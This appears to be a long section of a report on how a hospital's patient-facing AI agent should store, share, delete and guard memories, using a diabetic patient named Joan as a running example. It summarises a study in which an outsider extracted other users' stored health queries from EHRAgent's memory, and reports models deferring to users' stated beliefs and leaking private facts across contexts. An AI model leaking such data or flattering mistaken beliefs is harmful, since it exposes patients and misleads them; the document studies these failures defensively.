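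Pugh and colleagues used real text messages between 26 patients and human coaches, which they divided into 432 sessions. The messages were mostly about exercise and rarely mentioned medical problems, so they had a model write another 243 sessions, each with a planted discrepancy. The medical records were synthetic. They tested the engine twice, first with a correct list of memories and then with the memories the software had extracted.

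| Planted discrepancies | Sessions | Detected from correct memories | Detected from extracted memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 243 | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| Safety-critical | 83 | 86.7% | 75.9% |
| Involving a medicine | 92 | 89.1% | 77.2% |
| Involving an allergy | 6 | 100% | 66.7% |

Extraction was the weak point. The software at least partly captured about 71% of what it should have remembered, but fully captured only about a quarter. Ten safety-critical cases disappeared between the two tests, each because extraction had lost a clinical detail. For example, it merged a remark about taking a medicine into a general memory about lifestyle and dropped the drug's name. Extraction also captured less for patients with longer histories, which is a concern for an agent meant to run for years.

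Detection from extracted memories fell to 56.4% when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, because the newer model was less likely to flag anything. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but an operator should still repeat a test like this whenever it changes models.

In the real sessions, the engine flagged no contradictions, and none had been planted there. It flagged roughly two gaps for every five sessions, and a manual review found real clinical content in them. Someone has to read those flags, but Pugh and colleagues did not test what should happen next. The engine's severity ratings matched the intended level only 28% of the time, so they are too unreliable to decide which flags a nurse can skip. A model, not clinicians, produced the planted conversations and their labels.

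Even so, this design is the better starting point for a hospital. If Joan says she has stopped taking a medicine that her record lists as active, a nurse receives a question about it, whereas ordinary memory software would make the edit without telling anyone.

### Setting an expiry date

Pugh and colleagues also separate stable facts from changing states, and expiry dates can be based on the same distinction. An allergy should not expire, but it belongs in the medical record, where other clinicians can find it. The agent might keep a preference for morning calls for a year. A remark about sleeping badly this week is of little use after a month.

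When a clinical item reaches its date, the agent can ask about the subject again before the software deletes it. Asking "How are you sleeping?" gets a current answer without revealing what Joan said last time.

### The case against keeping little

A health agent can harm patients by forgetting what they told it. If it loses the record of an allergy, it may encourage a patient to take the wrong medicine. If it loses the record of Joan's relapse, it may congratulate her on a year without alcohol. The allergy row in the table above covers only six sessions, but two of the allergies in them went undetected because extraction had accidentally dropped details. A strict deletion policy would remove even more information.

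Stored memories can also make an agent's answers worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models by giving each a short list of memories about a user and then a question. In the median model, irrelevant memories distorted the answer in 53% of the cases built to test for this. Where the memories recorded the user's beliefs or identity, the median model deferred to them in 97% of cases when it should have answered objectively. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They are still a reason not to store a patient's mistaken belief about a drug as though it were a preference.

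*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) is the most direct test of how much to keep. It simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from US census data, such as age, income, disability and health insurance. A language model played each user through 80 sessions with a support agent, and the software saved a summary of every session. The agent read the earlier summaries in only one of the study's two versions. Leakage was the share of attributes that a model could then guess correctly from everything saved.

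Consulting memory raised both leakage and answer quality in all four models tested. It did so by changing what users said. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later session the agent assumes the shifts still change. The user agrees and adds a detail, which the agent also saves. In their opening messages, before the agent had replied, users stated an attribute outright about equally often whether or not their agent consulted memory. In later messages, they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without it.

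Kaneko and colleagues tried several remedies on two of the models. This table gives the average results for the two most relevant to an operator, with quality scored out of five:

| Version | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence with earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not consult memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Agent consults memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| The same, and told not to state or presuppose attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
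| The same, but software anonymises summaries before saving them | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The instruction removed the added leakage and barely reduced quality. Anonymising the summaries kept most of the gain in helpfulness but lost most of the gain in coherence, because the agent could no longer continue from where the last session ended. These results favour keeping useful facts and controlling what the agent says about them.

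It is only a partial answer, because leakage of 53% means that a thief with the saved summaries could still work out about half of the attributes. Some of these are easy to guess, since most Americans have health insurance, but an instruction about replies doesn't protect summaries copied from a server. Anonymising did little better. None of the remedies involved deleting old summaries. The gap between the two versions generally widened as sessions accumulated, so expiry dates might help, but nobody has shown this.

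A hospital would also need to adapt the instruction for a health agent. Kaneko and colleagues consider an agent to presuppose an attribute when it tailors its advice to one value of that attribute. Taken literally, the instruction would stop an agent from adjusting an exercise plan to a user's known disability, so the hospital would have to make an exception for clinical safety.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. In one pilot, eight people used an agent with memory on for some sessions and off for others. The sample was very small, but for all eight people the model inferred more new attributes with memory on, even though the researchers had asked them not to state any.

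### Making deletion reach every copy

Many systems "forget" an item by no longer retrieving it, which Ding and colleagues distinguish from erasing it. Derived copies can survive too, like a ChatGPT memory whose source chat is gone. Avoiding this depends on provenance, the link from a memory item back to the conversation, speaker and time it came from. If every summary, item and index passage carries the number of its source conversation, one deletion can find them all:

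1. Pause extraction for that patient, so that the software does not save the fact again halfway through.
2. Delete the source passage and every item and index entry with its number, including old versions.
3. Rewrite any summary that drew on it, using only the remaining sources. Editing out one word is not enough if the next sentence still mentions a support group.
4. Send the deletion to suppliers, and add its number to a list that staff apply again after restoring a backup. The list holds numbers only.
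5. Search for the fact in several different wordings, and ask the agent about it in a test session.

The last step should cover hints as well as the fact itself. Kaneko and colleagues found that summaries recorded both hints and plain statements, and sometimes guesses by the agent that users had not corrected. If the record of Joan's drinking is deleted but "meetings on Thursday evenings" remains, a model may well infer the drinking again.

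A note that a patient declined to discuss something can also reveal what they wanted to hide. In one version of the simulation, users avoided stating their attributes. When a user without health insurance refused to discuss insurance, the model's next guess was right 41% of the time, compared with 27% without a refusal. For insured users, accuracy fell from 90% to 71% after a refusal. The software should never replace a deleted item with a note such as "asked us to forget about alcohol".

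### When a court forbids deletion

An operator that builds all this may still have to keep the data. In January 2025, news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright told a federal court in New York that the company was deleting ChatGPT conversations that might be evidence. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), the judge ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

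OpenAI normally deletes chats from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers using its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their conversations.

OpenAI tried and failed to narrow the order to preserve user data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The same order applied to users who had deleted conversations about an illness.

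The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) explains that the court approved the agreement on October 9 and ended the duty as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep preserving data from certain accounts. That October, OpenAI said it was holding data from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The April chats were presumably ones that users had deleted less than 30 days before the order.

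In the continuing dispute over logs, the district court upheld orders on January 5, 2026 that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). De-identification removes names, but the simulation showed that people also describe themselves in other ways. In July the news organisations asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing search tools, and ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) adds that the company did not immediately respond. In November, Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling.

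A hospital is more likely to face a malpractice claim than a copyright suit, but the problem would be the same. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build a way to pause deletion by user, region or product. The hospital could then freeze only Joan's data in a dispute about her care. It should move the frozen copies somewhere the agent cannot search, or the agent could keep reminding Joan of things she asked it to forget. It should also not promise that deletion is always final.

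Discarding an item on the day of the call protects it better than any later deletion, because a court can't order an operator to preserve data that nobody stored. This only works if discarding is routine, because an operator that begins discarding after it learns of a claim may be destroying evidence.

### Joan's two facts

The stopped medicine and the drinking both affect Joan's diabetes care, and alcohol can push blood sugar dangerously low in people who take certain diabetes drugs.

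The medicine is the simpler case. The record presumably still lists it as active, so the software flags a contradiction and sends it to a nurse the same day, with the name of the drug, the date and the words Joan used. The nurse phones her and corrects the record. The agent can then read the corrected record, so the software deletes its own item.

The agent should also tell the nurse about the drinking, as something Joan said and not as a diagnosis. Here the agent should tell Joan that it is passing the information on, and if she objects, a nurse should decide what to do. The entry in the record can be one dated line stating that she reported drinking again. The agent keeps an equally short item for 90 days so that it doesn't congratulate her on staying sober. After that, it asks an open question about how things are going. If she also explained why she started drinking, the agent doesn't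 need to keep the explanation, which should be deleted with the transcript.

Moving the fact into the medical record lets more staff see it than if it stayed in the agent's memory, and Joan's daughter may be able to see it through the portal, so the hospital also needs to limit who can view the entry. If Joan later asks the hospital to forget what she said, it can clear the agent's copies, but the entry in the record will probably stay. HIPAA lets patients request corrections to a record but gives them no right to erase an accurate entry. The hospital should explain this to Joan before she relies on the delete button.

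But when Joan arrives unconscious months later, the agent's items will have expired, and the emergency doctors will depend on the record. If the nurse never dealt with the flag, the record will contain neither fact. The software should therefore suspend the expiry date of any item waiting for a clinician, and alert a supervisor if nobody has dealt with it within a few days.

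## Deciding what the agent may recall, and in front of whom

Suppose the agent keeps a short note about Joan's drinking for 90 days. In that time it may speak to Joan alone, to Joan with her daughter listening, and to a clerk who wants to move an appointment. Hospitals largely let their staff decide when to use such information, and check the access log afterwards. An agent's software can, and in most conversations should, check before each answer whether the note may be used in front of the people present.

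### Why hospitals let staff in first

Staff have many proper reasons to open a record. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals* lists direct care, complaints, safety investigations, legal action, reviews of deaths, clinical audit and teaching, among others. Software could check few of these against a schedule. Even doctors wanted clearer guidance. Pye (2026), in *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records*, reports that the British Medical Association requested "important clarifications" after the first version came out in July 2026.

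Timing is also a poor guide to whether access is appropriate. Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* gives the example of a doctor who sees a patient but writes the note 24 hours later. A rule that allowed access to records only during appointments would lock that doctor out.

Refusing access can also make care worse. In *Staff perspectives on the usability of electronic patient records*, a study of nursing homes, an auxiliary nurse in Belgium complained that the tablet listed her tasks but didn't show whether a resident had behavioural problems. One nurse in the study, however, thought auxiliaries should not see a dementia diagnosis, in case it changed how they treated the person.

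In its *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, NHS England asks for controls that protect information without stopping staff from doing their jobs, and that discourage misuse where blocking is "not possible or practical". For example, the NHS cannot block a named person from a family member's record but does audit all access, according to a UK minister's March 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*.

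People also tend to write stricter access rules in advance than they would accept in practice. In *Access Control Hygiene and the Empathy Gap in Medical IT*, Wang, Smith and Gettinger asked 164 staff of a teaching hospital to judge 13 decisions about access. One group judged them in the abstract, as a policy committee would, and the other imagined being in the situation. The second group wanted looser access than the first in seven cases and tighter access in two, both involving non-medical staff. The researchers had also seen healthcare organisations give up on access rules, allow everything and hope that audits would catch abuse.

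### Where that argument stops

The hospital's argument is about clinicians with unpredictable needs. An agent mostly talks to patients and relatives, and a refusal usually does them less harm. If the agent doesn't mention the drinking, Joan can bring it up herself, and her daughter can ask Joan or phone a nurse. The check also takes software almost no time, because it compares two short lists of names, whereas a doctor who must justify every record loses time with patients.

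Auditing works partly by deterrence. With its July letter, *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*, NHS England sent hospitals a campaign for posters and screensavers headed "Don't let curiosity kill your career". Such warnings have no effect on an agent, which has no career to lose. And if the agent tells a patient's daughter about the patient's drinking, a reviewer who finds the log entry the following week cannot undo the disclosure.

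The argument still holds when a clinician asks the agent about a patient. A nurse covering for a colleague may need a fact that nobody expected her to need. But the procedure in the previous section sends clinically important facts to the medical record, where staff already have wide access and their use of it is audited later. The operator can therefore keep the agent's own memory closed by default, with an emergency override, and leave the record as open as it is now.

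### Retrieval by relevance alone

Most memory software chooses items by how closely they match the current question, regardless of who is asking. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested how much an outsider could extract from such a system. One target was EHRAgent, which lets clinicians query a database of health records in ordinary language. EHRAgent stores past questions, which can themselves reveal a patient's condition, along with the code that answered them. For each new question, it retrieves the four most similar entries as examples for the model.

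The researchers filled the memory with 200 questions drawn from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital stays. They assumed an attacker who could only type queries and knew roughly what the agent was for. With 30 queries, this attacker obtained 50 of the 200 stored questions. Each query retrieves four items, so 30 queries could have returned at most 120. In 25 of the 30 queries, the agent output everything it had retrieved. The same method obtained 26 of 200 items from a shopping agent.

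How much the attacker obtained depended on the retrieval method and the size of the memory. EHRAgent compares questions by spelling. When the researchers had it compare meanings instead, the attacker obtained 20 or 27 items, depending on the model used for the comparison. With the original method, the attacker obtained more items from a larger memory but a smaller share, 59 of 500 compared with 31 of 50. The underlying fault in every version was that the software gave the model other people's questions and relied on it not to repeat them.

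Later studies have found that memories can leak without an attacker. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, ran seven models on the PersistBench cases. When the models received all of a user's memories, information from one part of the user's life affected an answer about another in 56.2% of the cases built to provoke this. Giving the models only memories that closely matched the question cut the figure to 24.4%. But they then failed to use a helpful memory in 71.3% of the cases that called for one, up from 23.3%.

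Hannoon and colleagues had more success by simply grouping the memories under headings such as health, finance and family. This reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and the models used helpful memories slightly more often. An operator might as well add the headings, but they only sort memories by topic, and Joan's drinking is relevant to a call about diabetes no matter who is listening.

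### Separation by user, role or purpose

Many products keep a separate memory for each user or each session. This protects Joan from strangers but handles shared conversations badly. Per-user memory puts the same "Joan" tag on what she said alone and what she said with her daughter on the line, so the software cannot tell them apart. With per-session memory, the agent cannot recall on Joan's next call what she and her daughter arranged on the last one.

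Hospitals already check roles, which handles the clerk well. For *The Requirements and Development Potential of Interdisciplinary Digital Health Data Exchange*, researchers asked a panel of experts in German-speaking countries who should see shared health records. All 16 approved access for emergency doctors, but only 44% approved it for administrative staff, and that share fell to 33% in the second round. However, roles are coarse, a weakness that *GPT, ontology, and CAABAC* finds in many published designs, and a daughter has no role in the hospital.

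In a purpose check, the agent asks what the information is for. The clerk needs to know when to phone Joan, but not why she stopped a medicine. This is a useful second check, but the agent usually has to trust the stated purpose.

### The audience rule

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a check based on who was there. Each memory item F has an audience, Aud(F), which by default is everyone present when the software recorded it. Each turn of a conversation C has a set of viewers, V(C), which is everyone present now. The software may load the item into the working context only if

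V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

The agent may recall an item only if everyone now present belongs to the item's audience. The software checks this before it calls the model, so the model never receives a forbidden item and cannot repeat it, no matter how someone asks.

Some items, such as the clinic's opening hours, are public. Their audience is U, the set of all possible participants, so the agent may recall them in any conversation. If the software cannot establish who is present, it assumes that everyone in U is and sets V(C) = U. The condition then becomes U ⊆ Aud(F), which only public items satisfy.

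Several properties follow from the definition:

- **One-way confinement.** If the software admits F, then everyone in V(C) is in Aud(F), so nobody present lacks permission. An item recorded with Joan alone can't enter a conversation that includes her daughter, because the daughter belongs to V(C) and not to Aud(F).
- **More recall in smaller groups.** Suppose V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂). Any item that passes in C₂ also passes in C₁, because V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂) ⊆ Aud(F). When the daughter hangs up, the agent can recall at least as much as before.
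- **A limit on planted content.** The software sets an item's audience from the list of people present, A, and ignores what the item says about itself. By confinement, the item can later reach only conversations where V(C) ⊆ A. A caller who dictates "share this with the whole clinic" does not widen the audience.

The last property protects confidentiality but not accuracy. If someone on a joint call falsely claims that Joan's doctor has doubled her dose, the agent may repeat the claim to Joan. Comparing patients' statements with the record, as the Verily design does, is a better defence against such false claims.

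The rule partly implements contextual integrity, the view that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Those norms cover both the recipient and the purpose of a disclosure, but the rule checks only the recipient. It would let a nurse who heard about the drinking while treating Joan ask about it later out of curiosity. An operator should therefore keep a check on why staff ask for information.

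### Joan, her daughter and the clerk

Suppose Joan reported the drinking on a call by herself. On another call, she and her daughter arranged a lift to the eye clinic. The rule gives these results:

| Who is present | Drinking, audience {Joan} | Lift, audience {Joan, daughter} | Opening hours, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan alone | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Joan and her daughter | Blocked | Admitted | Admitted |
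| Daughter alone | Blocked | Admitted | Admitted |
| Clerk | Blocked | Blocked | Admitted |
| Unknown | Blocked | Blocked | Admitted |

The clerk must not be able to tell that the agent is withholding something, which a reply like "I can't discuss that" would reveal. When someone looks up an entry directly, Liu's software returns the same "not found" reply whether the entry is forbidden or doesn't exist.

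The clerk's role may also let her open Joan's medical record, where the rule does not apply. The agent shouldn't make that record easier for her to get into. When it looks something up for her, it should use her permissions rather than its own. Otherwise, she could use it to get notes that the record system wouldn't show her.

Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant whose owner belongs to every audience. For a hospital's agent, the natural owner of the items about Joan is Joan. If her daughter calls separately and confides that she is worried about Joan, then Joan belongs to the audience for that remark, and the agent may repeat it to her. The operator should either warn relatives that this can happen or limit the audience for such items to the relative who confided them.

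### Knowing who is on the line

The rule depends on V(C) being right. Liu's software reads V(C) from the channel's own data, such as the members of a group chat, and assumes that the data are correct. A phone call provides only a number. If the daughter answers Joan's mobile, software that relies on the number will let the agent recall the drinking in front of her. The number also stays the same when Joan switches to speakerphone, so the software can't tell that other people may be listening.

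A cautious operator would treat every caller as unknown until she proves who she is. The agent would begin with public items only, ask for proof of identity, and then ask whether anyone else can hear. A date of birth is weak proof, because the daughter knows it. If someone joins later, the software has to rebuild the working context for the new group. It has to remove earlier parts of the same call as well as stored items, since Joan may have talked about drinking a minute before.

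An online account doesn't reliably show who is using it either. Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues (2018), in *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, interviewed ten patients aged 60 to 71 with chronic illnesses. Their medical centre offered proxy accounts, but these required paper forms, and none of the ten had set one up. Four had given a caregiver their own password. When the caregiver logs in with it, the software identifies them as the patient, and the audience rule lets them see everything.

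A sample of ten is too small to show how common this is, but the interviews show why it matters. One man did not want the neighbour who drove him to hospital to see that he drank alcohol, because she didn't drink. Another had HIV and had not told the friend who cared for him, though he would accept her finding out in an emergency. Eight of the ten had signed a HIPAA authorisation for a caregiver. So a signed form allows the hospital to talk to Joan's daughter, but it is poor evidence that Joan wants her daughter to know about the drinking.

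Official proxy accounts would not have solved this, because they showed caregivers everything the patient could see. Latulipe and colleagues suggest setting up access online with a simple checklist that keeps the full medical record and billing hidden unless the patient adds them. They also suggest asking at login whether the user is the patient or a caregiver. An agent could easily ask the same question, and many caregivers would presumably answer honestly if doing so didn't lock them out.

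For Joan, the hospital should give the agent's memory its own line on that checklist, switched off by default. Her daughter's proxy login then identifies the user as the daughter, and the agent recalls what the two of them have discussed. If Joan loses the capacity to decide and her daughter becomes her legal representative, HIPAA generally requires the hospital to treat the daughter as it would Joan. The operator would then have to change the item's owner.

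### Testing a rule that cannot leak by design

Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios in 13 groups, including attempts to pry, conflicting evidence about who was present, and planted content. No forbidden fact entered the context in any of them. The software fell back to public items in all 16 scenarios where it should have, and it never withheld an item that the rule allowed.

The result of zero follows from the design, as Liu notes, because software that loads an item only when V(C) ⊆ Aud(F) cannot load one when the condition fails. The comparison adds little, because the alternative in the test included the forbidden facts by definition. Such a test can still find a programming error, such as a search path that skips the check. Liu therefore also examined every path from storage to the model: recent messages, stored summaries and a knowledge graph (a database of people and things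 and the links between them). The graph did not yet contain test data in these scenarios.

An operator can run an equivalent test by planting a recognisable fact in Joan's private memory, starting a session as the clerk, and inspecting the exact text that the software sends to the model. Reading the agent's answers is not enough, because the model may receive a forbidden fact and not mention it.

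### Summaries, permissions and deletion

After the software records items, a model merges, rewrites and summarises them, and a summary that mixes a private call with a joint one has no obvious audience. A later paper by the same researcher, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), extends the rule to cover these changes.

When software records an item, it also sets who may hear it later, and it does not save the item if it cannot identify who was present. That rule is too strict for a health agent, which might fail to record a newly reported allergy. Sending the item to a nurse, who can find out who said it, would be safer.

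When software derives something new from old items, Liu allows these outcomes:

- It keeps the material apart and writes one summary for each audience.
- If the material has to stay together, the new item's audience is the intersection of the sources' audiences. A summary of Joan's private call and the joint call gets {Joan} ∩ {Joan, daughter} = {Joan}.
- Someone with authority grants access to one named audience for that one item.
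- If the software has lost track of the sources, it does not create the item, or it quarantines an existing one.

Separate summaries suit a health agent best. Intersections allow a summary to be shared only with people who may hear everything in it, so one private sentence makes the whole summary private. After a year of calls, the agent may have nothing left that it can say in front of the daughter.

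Joan can use a grant to share an item with someone else. If she allows the agent to discuss her drinking with her diabetes nurse, the software adds {Joan, nurse} to the item as a second audience. If she later allows the same for her daughter, it adds {Joan, daughter} as a third. The software tests each set separately and never combines them, so it still blocks the item on a call with both the nurse and the daughter. Joan may not want either of them to know that the other knows.

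Grants are given to named individuals, so when the diabetes nurse is on holiday, her replacement does not have one. The same problem led hospitals to open their records. This is another reason to send clinical facts to the medical record and reserve grants for relatives and a few regular staff.

The design also makes deletion more reliable. The software treats an item as current only while it can trace all the item's sources and none of them has been withdrawn. If Joan withdraws what she said about drinking, every summary based on it becomes unavailable from the next answer onwards, though the operator still has to erase the copies.

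Liu tested two versions of this software on 10,000 generated conversation histories with several participants. None of the 200,000 contexts the two versions assembled contained a forbidden item. Retrieval by relevance alone put at least one into 82% of its contexts. The histories were written to include facts about other people that retrieval was likely to select, so the 82% is weak evidence of how often a hospital's agent would leak.

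The results for recall are more informative, because the rule does not guarantee them. Liu measured how much of the evidence needed for an answer appeared among the five items the software retrieved, counting only evidence that the people present were entitled to see:

| Method | Needed evidence retrieved |
|---|---|
| Relevance alone | 67% |
| Separate memory for each session | 74% |
| Audience rule | 97% |
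| Relevance first, then removal of forbidden items | 97% |

Selecting by relevance alone did worst because facts about other people took up some of the five results. On one type of question, it found 97% of the evidence when there were no such facts and 62% when there were eight. The last row shows that the gain comes from checking permission, not from this particular software. Removing forbidden items after the search worked equally well here only because the software fetched 20 candidates and facts about other people never filled all 20 places. They might do so if one index held hundreds of patients' records.

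All of this comes from one researcher, who used invented data and keyword search. Liu also identifies the weak point. If the software mistakes one person for another, it will carry out the wrong decision. On a hospital's phone line, most of the work would be in identifying people correctly.

### Secrets that no single item contains

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can be sensitive in combination. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, the agent reads a public directory, which shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling, though the list doesn't need it.

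Yang and colleagues built 288 such cases, which they call MemJoin. In each one, the full history reveals a sensitive fact about a person that no single session reveals, and the final task does not require that fact. They gave six memory systems the sessions in order, let each retrieve up to five items, and had the same model write the answers, with instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. They ran each case three times and counted it as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the whole fact.

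The six systems disclosed the information in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model read the complete history. Storing and selecting memories therefore removed some of the risk, but it also created some. With A-Mem, a system that links notes to one another, the model disclosed 15 facts that it had not disclosed when reading the full history.

Links between records explain part of the disclosure. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the shared names and codes that connected separate records but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, another memory system. A privacy check that looks for sensitive words in each record would have found the same words before and after the replacement.

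They then tried five remedies across the full set of cases:

| Remedy | Disclosure, A-Mem | Disclosure, MemGPT | Tasks completed, A-Mem | Tasks completed, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 11.1% | 20% | 18% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 5.9% | 20% | 21% |
| Masking or generalising personal details | 0% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 1.4% | 19% | 21% |
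| Retrieving one item instead of up to five | 0% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 0.3% | 28% | 28% |

After the links were removed, the model refused requests about twice as often and gave less helpful answers when the task depended on the content, although this table shows almost no downside. The filter helped the model complete more tasks, mainly those that required it to leave personal details out of the answer. It acts only after the model has read everything, so it belongs with the controls on what the agent sends.

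The main results call for caution because they come from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that finished only about a fifth of the tasks. Other models judged its answers. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven small and mid-sized models. Disclosure from retrieved memories ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%, and larger models did not consistently disclose less. It is still unknown how the strongest current models would do.

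The audience rule helps with only part of this. If Joan gave each clue on a private call, the software blocks them all when her daughter is present. But suppose Joan mentions on one joint call that she is busy on Thursday evenings, and on another that she parks behind a certain church hall. A public page lists the hall's Thursday meeting as a support group for drinkers. The rule allows all three items, so the agent could combine them in front of the daughter and make a connection she might not have made herself.

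Rules that apply to one item at a time cannot prevent this. An operator can reduce the risk by having the agent retrieve as few items as the task allows, and by keeping it from looking up what a patient's codes, places and appointments mean unless the patient has asked. If the agent draws such a conclusion anyway, the software should not save it as a fact about Joan.

Merged summaries pose a related problem. The phone agent that Sanz Ausin and colleagues describe combines old and new memories after every call. Unless the software keeps a link to each source, nobody can later tell which sentence Joan said while she was alone. The knowledge graph in Liu's first system produced such summaries, and the software withheld them from everyone except the owner. In a small test for the later paper, limiting each derived item to people allowed to see all its sources kept all eight items available to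 those entitled to them, while withholding every derived item kept none available. This works only if the software has recorded the sources from the start. An operator with years of untagged summaries has to rebuild them from transcripts, if any remain, or show them only to the patient.

### The cost of blocking too much

The audience rule stops the agent from mentioning many harmless things. Joan was alone when she asked for calls before noon, so the agent can't mention that request with her daughter on the line. If, over dinner, Joan tells her daughter about the drinking, the agent has no way of knowing and keeps avoiding the subject. Liu accepts this because software that guessed who already knew what would sometimes guess wrong.

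Withholding some of the blocked items is riskier than withholding others. Suppose Joan told the agent about a drug allergy on a private call, and her daughter later phones to ask which painkiller to buy for Joan. Under the rule, the agent answers as though it had never heard of the allergy, so its general answer could harm Joan while looking like good advice. When anyone but the patient asks about medicines, the agent should ask about allergies every time and pass the caller to a nurse or pharmacist if the answer is uncertain.

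The better remedy is to ask Joan early. When she mentions an allergy, the agent can ask whether it may tell her daughter if the subject comes up, and save her answer as a grant for that item. Most people would probably agree. The agent shouldn't ask about every item, because patients who hear the same question ten times a call will start agreeing without listening. It could ask about safety facts and practical arrangements and leave everything else private unless Joan raises it.

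## Emergency access by break-the-glass

If Joan arrives at the emergency department unconscious, she can't consent, and the audience rule blocks her doctors because none of them was on the call when she said she was drinking again. Hospitals had the same problem with restricted records long before they had agents. They use an emergency override called break-the-glass. Staff can open a restricted record if they state a reason, and the hospital logs the access for later review. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can use, but not unnoticed. In some hospitals, though, staff have used the override so often that nobody could check each case.

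### How hospitals run it

Staff open most records through their ordinary roles without encountering the override. Hospitals usually reserve it for psychiatric notes, addiction treatment, genetic results and the records of colleagues or well-known people. Patients can sometimes add their own restrictions. In Norway, staff can bypass such a restriction in an emergency, according to *What does ‘sharing health information’ mean?*, a page on the national health portal Helsenorge.

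A typical override goes like this:

1. A doctor looks up the patient, and the system shows that the record is restricted.
2. A warning screen explains that the doctor has no ordinary right to open it and that someone will review the access.
3. The doctor picks a reason from a list or types one.
4. The system opens the record for a limited time.
5. It logs the doctor's name, the patient, the time and the reason.
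6. It alerts someone responsible. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, describe an email, text message or phone call to a person who can look into whether the access was justified.
7. A reviewer compares the stated reason with what was happening to the patient at the time.

Helse Stavanger's *Your rights regarding the sharing of health information* explains that the system records each time staff read a patient's information, and that the patient can see who did so.

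With break-the-glass access, nobody has to approve the request before the record opens. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, gives the usual justification that the availability of information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

### When the exception becomes routine

The best-known evidence of overuse comes from Norway. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. They found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The logs were also too large, and the stated reasons too uninformative, for anyone to check for misuse.

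The figures people usually quote from this study appear in a later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021). Staff had used the override on about half of some 100,000 patient records. The number of staff who used it is less clear. As the review is worded, 12,298 people used the override and made up about 45% of users, which implies about 27,300 users in total. If 12,298 was instead the total number of users, about 5,500 of them used the override. On either reading, thousands of staff were using a measure meant for emergencies.

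These figures are 20 years old and come from a system with narrow ordinary access. A hospital whose roles give staff access to more records should have fewer overrides, so half is a poor estimate for other hospitals.

Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested record systems at four large hospital trusts in April and May 2014. Its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, covers how overrides worked rather than how often staff used them, but it helps to explain the earlier numbers. Staff could normally open the records of patients currently under their department's care. If they gave a reason, they could also open the records of patients who had not yet arrived, were on another ward or had gone home. A separate emergency override, which two of the trusts used, gave access to every patient's records, even across the boundary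 between physical health and psychiatry or addiction treatment.

| Trust | Normal access before a visit | Normal access after a visit | Checks of the access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | None | 14 days | Well-known patients' logs twice a year, and complaints |
| Bergen | 7 days | 60 days | Emergency overrides monthly, others sporadically |
| St. Olavs, Trondheim | None | 30 days | About 10 a year |
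| North Norway, Tromsø | None | 30 days | 45 in three years |

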